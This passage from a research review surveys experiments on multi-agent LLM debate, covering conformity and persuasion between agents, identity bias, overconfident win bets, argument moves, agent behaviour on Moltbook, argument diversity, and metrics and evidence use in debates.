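Agents seem much less steady in other experiments. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) ran debates among three agents on GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, in every possible combination. The agents first answered alone, then debated for two rounds and voted. GPT-4o mini was the strongest when answering alone and Mistral the weakest. Each test used 100 questions and five repetitions. The table compares the vote on the opening answers with the vote after debate for six of the ten groups, in percent.

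| Group | Commonsense questions | Exam questions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Two GPT-4o mini, one Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
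| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |

Across all ten groups, debate lowered accuracy in 21 of 30 comparisons, including every one on commonsense questions. Many of the differences are no larger than the standard errors, which range from about 1 to 4 points. The clearest losses are in groups without GPT-4o mini. Replacing one of three Llama agents with a weaker Mistral agent roughly doubled the loss, but three Llama agents also lost accuracy when they debated each other, so the weaker member explains only part of it.

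When agents changed their answers in Wynn and colleagues' debates, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. In Ferreira and colleagues' debates, corrections were more common. Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no peer shared it, which Wynn and colleagues read as social pressure. But an agent is also more likely to be the only one with the right answer when the question is hard, and it may be unsure of that answer anyway. The study also has no condition in which agents revise without reading their peers' answers, so it doesn't show how many would have changed their answers regardless.

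Wynn and colleagues tried to make agents prioritize accuracy by promising them a payoff of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. Agents didn't clearly abandon fewer correct answers as a result, and in many cases they abandoned more.

### Influence depends more on the listener

Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, studied single exchanges between two agents. They used seven open models, which were large and small versions from Google, Meta and Alibaba plus OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The models did three tasks. They judged whether a text was positive or negative, answered yes-or-no commonsense questions, and judged whether a remark was sarcastic or literal. Each model first answered every item ten times alone, with an explanation. When two models gave different answers, one model, the listener, saw its own answer and explanation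 next to those of the other, the speaker, and answered again.

The influence score is the change in how often the listener gives the speaker's answer. If a listener never calls a remark sarcastic when alone, but does so 7 times out of 10 after reading an argument that it is sarcastic, the score is 0.7. If the rate instead falls from 3 times out of 10 to 1 out of 10, the argument has backfired and the score is −0.2.

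Most pairs of models had influence scores above 0.5. Google's Gemma 27B was the easiest to move. When alone on the sarcasm task, it gave the same answer all ten times for about 98 percent of the remarks, yet its average score as a listener was 0.89. The score for gpt-oss-20b was only 0.28, although it gave mixed answers on 58 percent of the remarks. Across the four largest models and three tasks, more consistent models were easier to persuade (rank correlation 0.61). Part of this may come from how the score works. If two listeners both end up giving the speaker's answer 7 times out of 10, one that never gave it before scores 0.7, while one that already gave it half the time scores only 0.4 because its answers changed less. Even so, consistent answers don't indicate that a model will resist persuasion.

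Scores depended more on which model was listening than on which was speaking. The standard deviation of average scores was 0.19 across listeners and 0.10 across speakers. Larger models were not reliably more persuasive. Within the Gemma and Llama families, a small model shifted a large model's position about as much as the large model shifted the small one's, or more.

Laustsen and colleagues then changed what the listener saw in the sarcasm task. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 72 billion each served as the other's listener.

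| What the listener saw | Llama's score as listener | Qwen's score as listener |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers, with explanations | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Only the speaker's answer and explanation | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Both answers, without explanations | 0.45 | 0.53 |

Qwen resisted changing its answer mainly because it was shown that answer and its reasons for it. When either was missing, it changed its answer easily. Llama's answers shifted by about the same amount in all three conditions, so seeing an earlier answer doesn't have this effect on every model.

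### What might explain the difference

The three studies differ in almost every part of their design, so they don't contradict one another. The following is an interpretation, because no experiment has put the same agents through all three procedures.

Some of the gap comes from what the studies count. Laustsen and colleagues measured only exchanges between agents that disagreed, while Qian counted every turn, including many in which a peer had just agreed. In Qian's sampled turns, agents switched about 17 percent of the time when a peer had leaned toward disagreement, compared with roughly 5 percent overall. Even 17 percent is far below the influence scores for sarcasm, so the difference in counting can't explain the whole gap.

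The type of question probably affects whether agents change their minds, but they don't simply defend opinions and give up facts. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that models were easier to persuade on debatable claims than on exam questions they had answered correctly. How settled the model's answer is may matter more than whether the question is about opinion or fact. For example, a model may lean firmly toward one view of whether university matters more for boys, but have little to go on when deciding whether a short remark is sarcastic.

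Prior commitment would help explain why Qian's agents kept their answers so consistently. Each had written a full paragraph defending its answer, and the probability of that answer jumped once it was written. The test that hid Qwen's earlier answer supports this explanation, but the same change didn't affect Llama, which limits it. Commitment alone can't explain Wynn and colleagues' results either, because their agents also saw what they had written before.

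The prompts differed in how much they encouraged agents to change their answers. Wynn and colleagues presented the other agents' reasoning as "additional advice" and asked for an updated answer, and Laustsen and colleagues asked the listener to reconsider. Qian asked each agent for its own considered position. An agent that follows instructions well could look persuadable under the first two prompts and stubborn under Qian's.

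Finally, Qian's agents ran on newer models that reason before they answer. When Zhao and colleagues switched on models' reasoning mode, the rate at which the models gave in to wrong arguments on exam questions fell by 3.4 points on average, or by 10.4 when the persuader also shared its reasoning. Newer models may therefore be more likely to keep their answers in general, though this also makes them harder to correct when they are wrong.

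### Whose answer it is

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tested whether agents judge arguments only by their content or also by who made them. They removed the words that tell an agent which answer is its own and which is a peer's. Each debate had five copies of one model, and each copy read one peer's response. They looked at cases where an agent and its peer had disagreed, and measured *conformity*, the chance that the agent adopts the peer's answer, and *obstinacy*, the chance that it repeats its own.

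They explain both with the count model from their earlier study, *Debate or Vote*. There, an agent added one to the count of each answer it read. Here, the agent's own answer and the peer's answer can have different weights. Suppose an agent has a count of 6 for its own answer and 4 for its peer's, and gives its own answer a weight of 1 and the peer's a weight of 3. Then:

conformity = (4 + 3) / 14 = 50%

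obstinacy = (6 + 1) / 14 = 50%

Without names, the agent can't favour either side. If both answers get a weight of 2, conformity falls to 6/14, or 43 percent, and obstinacy rises to 8/14, or 57 percent. Conformity minus obstinacy was 0 with names and is −14 points without them. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives the *identity bias*, which is 14 points here. A positive value means the agent gives a peer's answer extra weight because it comes from a peer, and a negative value means it favours its own.

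Choi and colleagues tested five models on four sets of questions. Identity bias was positive in 18 of the 20 combinations. The largest was for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on medical exam questions:

| Model and questions | Conformity and obstinacy with names | Conformity and obstinacy without names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, medicine | 80.0% and 19.2% | 51.2% and 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medicine | 54.3% and 39.2% | 39.2% and 54.9% |
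| Mistral 7B, school mathematics | 23.3% and 53.5% | 30.2% and 45.9% |

Qwen adopted its peer's answer four times out of five when it knew which answer was its own, and about half the time when it didn't. The peer was a copy of the same model, so there was no reason to expect it to be more reliable. Mistral was the exception and favoured its own answers on two of the four sets.

Anonymous answers also changed which mistakes agents made. For the same Qwen model on medical questions, the rate at which agents abandoned a right answer for a peer's wrong one fell by 64.3 percent, and the rate at which they corrected a wrong answer after reading a right one by only 14.9 percent. This seems likely to improve accuracy, by an amount that depends on how often each situation comes up.

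Choi and colleagues say that anonymity eliminates identity bias. This is partly true by definition, because they measure the bias as whatever anonymity removes. They also predict from their theory that copies of one model will be as likely to conform as to keep their own answers once names are removed. Qwen's results on medicine closely match this prediction, but Llama and Mistral still favoured their own answers by almost 16 points in the rows above. An agent might recognise its own wording, or something other than identity might still affect its choice.

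Laustsen and colleagues separated content from ownership in another way, by showing each agent its own answer and explanation labelled as the peer's, and the peer's labelled as its own. With the correct labels, gpt-oss-20b moved the large Llama model by 0.58 on the sarcasm task, and Llama moved gpt-oss by 0.11. With the labels exchanged, Llama moved by 0.43 and gpt-oss by 0.39, each toward its own mislabelled answer. Both models in this pair thus gave more weight to the content of gpt-oss's explanations, whichever model they were attributed to.

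### Who speaks first, and who is told to be stubborn

Xu and colleagues found that when agents take turns, a strong model has much less influence if it speaks after two weaker ones. Order isn't the only factor, because a strong agent that speaks last faces two answers, and the second weak agent wrote its answer after reading the first. The strong agent may therefore be yielding to a small majority rather than to whoever spoke first.

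Later answers can also have more influence. Xu and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this when they had agents write independently and changed only the order in which a reader saw the answers. Speaking early helps because it affects what the others write, which it couldn't do here because the agents wrote independently.

Xu and colleagues then tested whether personality instructions could help a strong agent that speaks last regain its influence. They used two of the "Big Five" traits, agreeableness (a readiness to accommodate others) and extraversion (which includes assertiveness and expressiveness). Without these instructions, the strong agent's answer won 58.8 percent of the disagreements. The table shows, in percentage points, how agreeableness changed the agent's influence and the group's accuracy.

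| Instruction | Strong agent's influence | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent less agreeable | +9.6 | +1.6 |
| Strong agent more agreeable | −11.1 | −5.1 |
| Weak agents less agreeable | −4.8 | −2.4 |
| Weak agents more agreeable | +3.8 | 0.0 |

The less agreeable side always had more influence. This is partly because the instructions described how a less agreeable agent should behave in a debate, so the result shows that agents follow instructions, not that they have personalities. A shorter prompt without those descriptions gave broadly the same pattern, but Xu and colleagues tried it on only one pair of models.

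Giving the strong agent more influence didn't always improve accuracy. When only the strong agent was made less agreeable, accuracy was 68.1 percent. Making the weak agents more agreeable as well raised the strong agent's influence to 71.4 percent but lowered accuracy to 67.2 percent, so the weak agents evidently had something to contribute. Letting the strong agent speak first, without any personality instructions, was simpler and gave 68.8 percent accuracy.

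By contrast, an agent's side lost 3 to 4 points of influence whether Xu and colleagues told the agent to be more extraverted or less extraverted. Accuracy fell by 2.2 to 2.5 points when the strong agent had the instruction and rose by at most 0.8 points when the weak agents had it. Perhaps playing any such character makes an agent slightly less convincing, much as odd personas lowered accuracy in Ferreira and colleagues' debates.

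### How long the argument is

Zhao and colleagues had seven models try to persuade one another in single exchanges. On exam questions, the persuader argued for a wrong option against a listener that had answered correctly. On debatable claims, it argued for a different stance from the listener's. Some of the persuaders were reasoning models, and the experimenters could add the text of their reasoning to the argument. This made them more persuasive, but much of the benefit remained when other text of the same length took its place:

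| What accompanied the argument | Listeners persuaded |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless filler | 62.3% |
| Random tokens | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

Real reasoning added 19.5 points, filler added 16.0, and repetition added more than either. Content still mattered, since another model's reasoning, which could contradict the argument, made it less persuasive than no reasoning. On exam questions, every persuader defended a wrong answer, so the study can't show whether agents prefer good reasons to bad ones there. *When Debate Helps* tested this with explanations of equal length and found that correct ones moved agents more. Agents can respond to both the quality and the length of an argument, so a bad argument may persuade them more than a good one if it is longer.

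Writing more doesn't guarantee an agent more influence in an ordinary debate. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, highly extraverted agents generally wrote longer justifications than less extraverted ones, but this gave them no consistent advantage. The differences in length may have been too small to matter, or the other agents' replies may have offset them.

An argument can become less persuasive when another model restates it. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests on exam questions, Qwen3-32B persuaded a small Tencent model 54.2 percent of the time directly, but only 19.6 percent of the time when Llama 3 8B took in its argument and restated it. On debatable claims, the restated argument was sometimes slightly more persuasive than the original, so chains of debating agents may spread errors about such claims more easily than errors about facts.

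A warning can make listeners more resistant. When Zhao and colleagues told listeners to check a message's logic and evidence and look for unsupported or merely rhetorical claims, the listeners gave in less often. But Zhao and colleagues note that the same instruction can stop an agent from accepting a good correction.

### Both sides grow more confident

Agents that argue for a fixed side can't change their answers, but they can still recognise that they are losing. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten leading models of early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini, hold 60 debates on six policy motions. In each debate, both sides gave an opening, a rebuttal and a final speech. After every speech, each model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning.

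Exactly one side wins each debate, so well-calibrated bets should average 50. They averaged 72.9 after the opening speeches, 77.7 after the rebuttals and 83.3 at the end, when both sides put their chances at 75 percent or more in 61.7 percent of the debates. Prasad and Nguyen call this logically impossible, which is a slight overstatement. Each model bet before it saw its opponent's latest speech, so both could reasonably rate their chances above 50 percent for a while, but that can't explain an average of 83.

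Each model might have thought its opponent was weaker, so Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate copies of themselves:

| Debate | Average opening bet | Average final bet |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 83.3 |
| Copies, told that their opponent is equally capable | 64.1 | 75.2 |
| Copies, also told that their chance is exactly 50 percent | 50.0 | 57.1 |
| Copies, with bets visible to both sides | 63.5 | 74.2 |

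Even models that had just been told their chance of winning was 50 percent raised their bets as the debate went on. Human college debaters in an earlier study also overestimated their chances, putting them at 65 percent on average, but their estimates varied far more than the models' opening bets.

The experiment casts doubt on giving confident agents' votes more weight, as *ReConcile* does. If confidence rises on both sides whatever the opponent argues, late confidence scores carry little information about who is right. The trained confidence scores in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* are one attempt to fix this. The experiment doesn't show that arguing for a claim makes a model believe it, because the models were assigned their sides and confidence in winning isn't the same as belief in a position.

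A simpler fix is to ask models to consider the opposing case. When Prasad and Nguyen told copies of a model to think through why they would win and why their opponent could, the average bet rose from 67.0 to 70.1. This was a smaller rise than without the instruction, but the opening bets were still well above 50.

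## How agents answer one another's arguments

An agent that changes its answer may have found a fault in its own reasoning, or it may just have gone along with its peers. Its reply to a peer's argument can help show which. To compare replies, researchers sort them by the *move* the agent makes in each one.

Suppose someone argues that a café should open on Sundays because the bakery next door is busy then. These invented replies show the main ways agents answer an argument.

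| Move | What the reply does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | Argues that the conclusion is false | "We'd lose money, because Sunday wages are double." |
| Undercutting | Denies that the premise supports the conclusion | "People queue there for bread, which we don't sell." |
| Attacking the speaker | Targets the person making the argument | "You only want the overtime." |
| Conceding | Accepts the argument | "You're right, we should open." |
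| Restating | Puts the argument in other words | "A full bakery means customers on our doorstep." |
| Not engaging | Leaves the argument alone | "Sundays always make me think about time." |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting a conclusion from undercutting the argument for it. If a wall looks red, learning that a red lamp is shining on it removes the reason to think the wall is red, but gives no reason to think it's another colour. In the coat debate, pointing out that the second price change applies to 120 euros undercuts the argument for 100. Replying only "96" contradicts the answer without showing what is wrong with the argument.

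### Replies to attacks on character

Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026), in *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs*, tested how agents respond to attacks on their character. They took 97 exchanges from US presidential debates in which one candidate attacked another's character and the other replied. Five models then wrote replies to the same attacks, first as generic debaters and then in the persona of the attacked candidate, with background from Wikipedia. The researchers sorted all the replies into rebuttals, undercutting replies and counterattacks on the opponent's character. They counted an attack on a premise, such as "the bakery is empty on Sundays", as a rebuttal.

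The table gives percentages. The last three rows are for individual models playing the candidate.

| Who replied | Rebuttal | Undercutting | Counterattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real candidates | 59 | 9 | 32 |
| Generic debaters, average of five models | 67 | 18 | 15 |
| Candidate personas, average of five models | 76 | 7 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64 | 10 | 26 |
| Grok 4.1 | 71 | 4 | 25 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91 | 7 | 2 |

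On average, the models counterattacked about half as often as the candidates. Personas brought the models' rates of undercutting and counterattacks closer to the human rates but took their rate of rebuttals further away. The three gaps add up to 34 points both with and without personas. Gajewska and colleagues' conclusion that personas moved the models toward human behaviour is therefore only partly true.

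To explain why counterattacks can work, Gajewska and colleagues use a simple formula:

acceptance of an argument = its logical status × the speaker's credibility

Both factors in the formula are either 0 or 1. A successful attack on character sets the speaker's credibility to 0, so the speaker's arguments fail however good they are. If an opponent says that a candidate lacks stamina, the candidate can rebut the claim with evidence of stamina or attack the opponent's honesty. If the attack on honesty works, the original attack no longer counts. The formula is crude because it would also make listeners reject a valid proof from a known liar.

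Gajewska and colleagues attribute the shortage of counterattacks to safety training. This is plausible, particularly because the models that did counterattack often became abusive. But the experiment included no models without safety training, and the large differences between models suggest that such training doesn't always have this effect. Whether the shortage is a problem depends on the purpose of the debate. It makes a simulation of politicians less realistic, but it doesn't hinder a group trying to solve a mathematics problem.

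Two of the three annotators, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1, were also among the models being tested. They agreed fairly well with the third, a human expert (Cohen's kappa of 0.62 and 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The benchmark also had no category for conceding or for ignoring the attack, so it can't measure how often models did either.

### What happens without an assigned debate

Debate software makes agents read and reply to one another. Agents have more freedom to ignore each other on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared in early 2026. People connect their agents to the network, and each agent regularly downloads a checklist from Moltbook with instructions to look at the feed and perhaps comment or post.

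*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days and labelled the relations between messages with a classifier trained on human debates and social media conversations. The classifier found no argumentative relation in 64.6 percent of comment-to-post pairs, support in 34.2 percent, restatement in 1.3 percent and conflict in 0.01 percent. Restatements and unrelated comments became more common as chains of comments grew longer.

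*Agents Repair — or Just Reply?* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares five Moltbook communities with five Reddit communities on similar subjects. It uses Reddit comments from 2018 to 2021 to avoid text written by AI. On average, 6.4 percent of Moltbook comments replied to another comment rather than to the original post, compared with 66.3 percent on Reddit. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) similarly reports that only 6.5 percent of Moltbook comments received a reply.

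Zhang and colleagues then searched for challenges, which are replies with phrases such as "source?" or "that's wrong", and looked at what followed. A *repair* is a response that deals with the challenge, for example by clarifying the claim, correcting it or giving evidence.

| After a challenge | Reddit | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody replied | 58.8% | 1.8% |
| The challenged author returned | 40.9% | 1.2% |
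| The author replied directly with a repair phrase, such as "I meant" | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 found a repair | 47.4% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 found a repair | 22.2% | 1.5% |

Searching for set phrases misses about half of all repairs, which helps explain why the two model judges found so many more on Reddit. The judges' estimates of how common repair is on Reddit differ, but both are at least 15 times as high as their estimates for Moltbook. When Moltbook authors came back, they often dealt with the criticism. In a sample of 100 clearer challenges, nine had any further activity, and GPT-5.4 found a repair in five of those.

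Many of the Moltbook "challenges" weren't challenges. GPT-5.4 confirmed only 22 percent of a sample from Moltbook, compared with 66 percent of one from Reddit. Correcting for this shrinks the difference in how often anyone replied from about 33-fold to about 11-fold, which is still large.

The same data suggest that Zerhoudi and colleagues' figure for conflict, 0.01 percent, is too low. In Moltbook's philosophy community, the challenge phrases matched 171 of 1,520 replies to comments. If 22 percent of these matches were real challenges, they made up about 2.5 percent of such replies. Some challenges only ask for evidence and aren't conflicts, but a classifier trained on people's arguments may well miss disagreement between agents.

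### Platform design or the agents

Zhang and colleagues tested how much seeing a challenge affects whether a model repairs its claim. They gave four models the same challenges and varied whether the model could see the text, whether it received a notification, and whether it had more than one turn. Seeing the text had the largest effect in three of the four models. It raised the rate of repair phrases by 7 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b and by 42 for a small Llama model. GPT-5.4 used such phrases 40.9 percent of the time when it saw the challenge and 7.8 percent when it saw no text. When it saw an unchallenging comment of the same length, the rate was 7.3 percent, so the model was responding to the criticism and not just to the extra text.

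Unsurprisingly, models rarely answer criticism they can't read, but the experiment doesn't show how often Moltbook agents couldn't read the criticism. The repair phrases also include "you're right" and "good point", which an agent can write without correcting anything.

Until about March 1, 2026, Moltbook's checklist for agents had no step for checking their posts for replies, and 91.4 percent of post authors never commented in their own threads. A new version then made responding to activity on an agent's own posts the top priority. In the four days of data that followed, the share of threads in which the author took part went from 13.1 to 12.7 percent. The same version included an instruction not to post just because some time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48 percent, which suggests that many agents were following the new checklist. Four days may be too short to see a change in replies,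 but the result is evidence that the checklist was not the only reason authors rarely commented in their own threads.

Zerhoudi and colleagues treat authors' absence as a habit of the models because it persisted through every change of instructions, but elsewhere they attribute it to the missing step. Their data can't show which explanation is correct, because they introduced the right instruction only at the end.

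The setting seems to affect how agents write. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), agents with personas wrote comments averaging 36 words, close to the 34 for people on Reddit. Moltbook comments averaged 68 words and often turned the subject toward AI identity or meaning. But Moltbook's agents didn't have the same personas or answer the same posts, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the platform. Moltbook's accounts also can't be treated as a sample of independent agents. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) notes that one person may control several accounts and that some posts may come from people imitating agents.

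Platform design probably explains much of the silence after a challenge, but maybe not all of it. GPT-5.4 used repair phrases 2.2 to 3.2 percent of the time even when it couldn't see the challenge, got no notification and had only one turn. A better test would run the same models on a platform with Reddit's threads and notifications. The Moltbook results don't imply that agents will fail to respond in an assigned debate, because there the software delivers the arguments to every agent.

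### A narrow range of arguments

Even agents that respond to one another may have few different arguments to offer. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,039 short essays that people had written for 195 New York Times debates. They had GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and MiniMax models write essays on the same questions, without seeing one another's work. The researchers then used a model to extract each essay's main argument, and counted an argument as unique if no other in the same group was substantially the same.

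A larger group has more chances of containing a match, so they compared groups at equal sizes. If an argument has *d* matches among *n* essays, the chance that it looks unique in a random sample of *m* essays that includes it is:

C(*n* − 1 − *d*, *m* − 1) / C(*n* − 1, *m* − 1)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. For example, if two of nine writers make the same argument, each has a 35/70, or 50 percent, chance of looking unique in a sample of five.

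By this measure, 65.3 percent of the human arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 percent of the models' arguments. For longer essays in the Boston Review, the figures were 78.6 and 18.4 percent. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene but no longer pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued this, while others discussed subjects such as religious purification or cultural differences.

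The 3.4 percent figure probably exaggerates the difference. Kim and colleagues chose one representative argument from several essays by each model, and five typical arguments are more likely to match than five individual ones. When they asked each model for a varied set of essays, between 45 percent (GPT) and 82 percent (Gemini) of the arguments were unique. But a typical model still covered only about half of the distinct human arguments, and all five together covered 73.9 percent.

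Personas made the models' supporting arguments somewhat more varied, but not as varied as those of different people. Kim and colleagues gave models a human writer's main argument, biography and tone, and compared the supporting arguments they produced. This part of the study covered 16 debates in which enough people and models shared a main argument.

| Who wrote the essays | Unique supporting arguments |
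|---|---|
| Different people | 41.0% |
| Different models, without a persona | 9.1% |
| One model imitating different writers | 18.4% |
| Different models imitating one writer | 6.8% |

Changing the writer produced more variety than changing the model, so a group of agents built on several models may start a debate with fewer arguments than its designer expects. This matters most when the aim is to explore a contested question. On a question with one right answer, agreement may just mean that the models are right. Kim and colleagues didn't measure whether the unusual arguments were good.

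They tested six automatic evaluators, including reward models, which developers train to predict people's preferences. Among the human essays, those with common arguments beat those with unique ones in 59 to 75 percent of debates, depending on the evaluator. Common arguments may be better on average, but a model judge with this preference could mark down an agent for raising a good point that nobody else had thought of.

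### Scoring influence from changes in position

*A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces measures of whether one agent dominated a debate and whether the group agreed too quickly, which labels on single replies don't show. The measures are mainly for questions without a correct answer. In each round, every agent gives a stance from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and a model judge scores the agent's reasoning from 0 to 1.

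*Engagement* is the average size of agents' stance changes, each multiplied by the reasoning score. *Responsiveness* measures how often an agent moves closer to its peers' average stance from the previous round, also weighted by the reasoning score. Suppose an agent at 2 has peers at 0 and −2, whose average is −1. If the agent moves to 1, its distance from that average falls from 3 to 2, so the move counts as responsive. With a reasoning score of 0.8, the move adds 0.8 to each measure's total.

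For *influence asymmetry*, an agent earns credit whenever a peer moves closer to the stance the agent held in the previous round. If *p* is each agent's share of all the credit and there are *A* agents, then:

asymmetry = 1 − (−Σ *p* log *p*) / log *A*

The result is 0 when all agents have equal influence and 1 when one agent has all of it. Shares of 80, 10 and 10 percent give 0.42.

*Balance* is meant to detect sudden agreement and unstable debates. It uses the standard deviation of the stances as a measure of disagreement. For a debate of *T* rounds:

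balance = (1 − largest fall in one round / total fall) × (1 − reversals / (*T* − 2))

A reversal is a switch between falling and rising disagreement. Balance is 0.75 if disagreement falls by the same amount from each round to the next over five rounds, and 0 if the whole fall happens in one round.

The main weakness of these measures is that they account for the content of replies only through the judge's reasoning score. An agent that answers every objection well but keeps its stance counts as unresponsive. An agent persuaded by a lone dissenter can also count as unresponsive, because it may move away from the average. An agent also gets credit for influence when a peer moves toward it for reasons other than its arguments. If no agent moves, disagreement neither falls nor reverses, so balance is a perfect 1 even though engagement is 0. The measures therefore need to be read together.

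Pitre and colleagues tested the measures by telling agents to misbehave. Each measure fell most under the kind of misbehaviour it was designed to detect. For example, stubborn agents reduced engagement by 81 percent, and early agreement reduced balance by 76 percent.

They also asked people to choose the better of two debates about city planning or politics. The average of the four measures matched the human majority's choice 70 to 75 percent of the time, compared with 56 to 63 percent for a model judge. But they had told people to consider engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence, so some of this agreement came from the instructions.

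In a test on 100 exam questions, when the opening majority was wrong, debates with high scores reached the right answer 74 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for those with low scores. This comparison has a similar problem, because several of the measures reward changing answers, which agents have to do to correct a wrong majority.

In the politics debates, mixed-model groups scored higher than same-model groups on balance (0.20 against 0.12), but barely differed on engagement (0.24 against 0.23) or responsiveness (0.15 against 0.14). By the balance measure, mixing models made agreement more gradual.

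### Keeping a record of commitments

Another way to score a debate is to track what each side has accepted. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) introduces PERSUASIO, which does this using rules that the argumentation theorist Henry Prakken published in 2006. A debater can make a claim, ask why, give reasons, question a statement, concede or retract. The system labels each sentence with one of these moves and updates a list of the statements each debater is committed to.

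In the café debate, one side might begin by claiming that the café should open on Sundays. If the other side asks why, the first can answer that the bakery is busy, which adds that premise to its list. The other side can concede this premise and keep arguing, but it loses if it concedes that the café should open on Sundays. The first side loses if it retracts its original claim. A debate without a winner after 40 turns is a draw, and debates with people also have a 30-minute limit.

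Robinson and colleagues ran 192 debates on UK politics among 13 students and nine systems built on GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. They ranked the debaters by wins and losses. In a separate test, crowdworkers compared short excerpts and chose the more persuasive debater.

In the crowdworkers' judgements, all nine systems ranked above every student. In the ranking by wins and losses, however, a student came first and five of the top ten were students. A version of GPT-4o with several sub-agents and a database of arguments ranked first with the crowdworkers but thirteenth by wins and losses.

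Robinson and colleagues interpret this as a gap between sounding persuasive and arguing logically. But wins and losses are a poor measure of logic, because PERSUASIO doesn't check whether a premise is true or whether a reason supports its claim. Each model also decides for itself whether it has conceded or retracted its claim, so how readily it concedes can determine the result regardless of how strong its case is. Not every pair of debaters met, and Robinson and colleagues didn't test whether the differences between the rankings could be due to chance. A separate judge, like the one Qian used to label agreement in replies, could at least check whether a debater had conceded.

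## How agents use and cite evidence

In Robinson and colleagues' debates, an invented statistic could help a debater as much as a real one, because the system didn't check whether premises were true. Citing a source makes checking possible, but four separate things need to be checked.

Suppose two agents are still arguing about whether the café should open on Sundays. One objects that double wages would use up the takings. The other replies, "The council's 2025 survey counted 900 people an hour on our street on Sundays." The first answers, "The staff would hate it." The exchange and the survey are invented for this example.

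| Question | In the café debate |
|---|---|
| Existence: is there such a source? | Yes. The council published a survey in 2025. |
| Support: does the source contain what the agent claims? | No. It counted 900 people an hour on Saturdays and 300 on Sundays. |
| Relevance: does it bear on the point in dispute? | Partly. More passers-by could mean more takings, but the count doesn't show whether they would cover the wages. |
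| Response: does the opponent deal with it? | No. "That's the Saturday figure" would have been a response. |

A citation can pass any of these checks and fail the others. Correcting the figure to 300 would make the citation accurate but no more relevant. A program can check whether a source exists by searching a database, but the other checks require a person or a model to read and understand the text.

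### Where agents get their evidence

An agent with no documents and no search tool has to cite from memory, and it can invent a convincing reference. Many designers therefore supply the evidence, and some give it to only part of the group. In a setup from *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), an "evidence reader" extracts the answer from the documents, while agents without access to them rely on their role and the debate so far. According to *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), debate among copies of one model won't necessarily help if they all have the same gaps in their evidence.

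Software can also check quotations. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), debaters mark their quotations, and the system gives verified ones a different marker. This stops an agent from passing off an invented quotation as verified, but the agent can still misinterpret a real one.

Other systems let agents search a large collection during the debate. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Debater*, built such a collection from 1,000 debates in Chinese-language tournaments. A model labels each stored speech with the kinds of argument it uses, such as analogy or expert opinion, and rates how well it uses them. The system then writes a new speech in four steps:

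1. One agent reduces the opponent's speeches to simple relations, such as "A causes B", and looks for contradictions and unsupported assumptions.
2. Another agent picks keywords from the debate. The software finds stored speeches that contain them and ranks these by similarity to the current debate.
3. The system selects speeches with highly rated kinds of argument and uses them to draft a reply.
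4. A further agent checks that the draft keeps to its side, is relevant and uses the chosen kinds of argument. If it doesn't, the system revises it.

None of these steps checks whether a retrieved case is true. The collection holds what debaters said, not the sources they relied on, so a false statistic could pass from an old debate into a new one.

Li and colleagues had the system write the next speech in 32 debates that weren't in the collection. InspireScore, an automatic measure, includes a "Fact" score for whether the information in a speech is correct, credible and relevant.

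| Method | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.226 | 0.158 | 0.190 |
| Model with retrieved text in its prompt | 0.609 | 0.582 | 0.567 |
| Agent4Debate, another multi-agent system | 0.631 | 0.590 | 0.618 |
| R-Debater | 0.627 | 0.594 | 0.701 |

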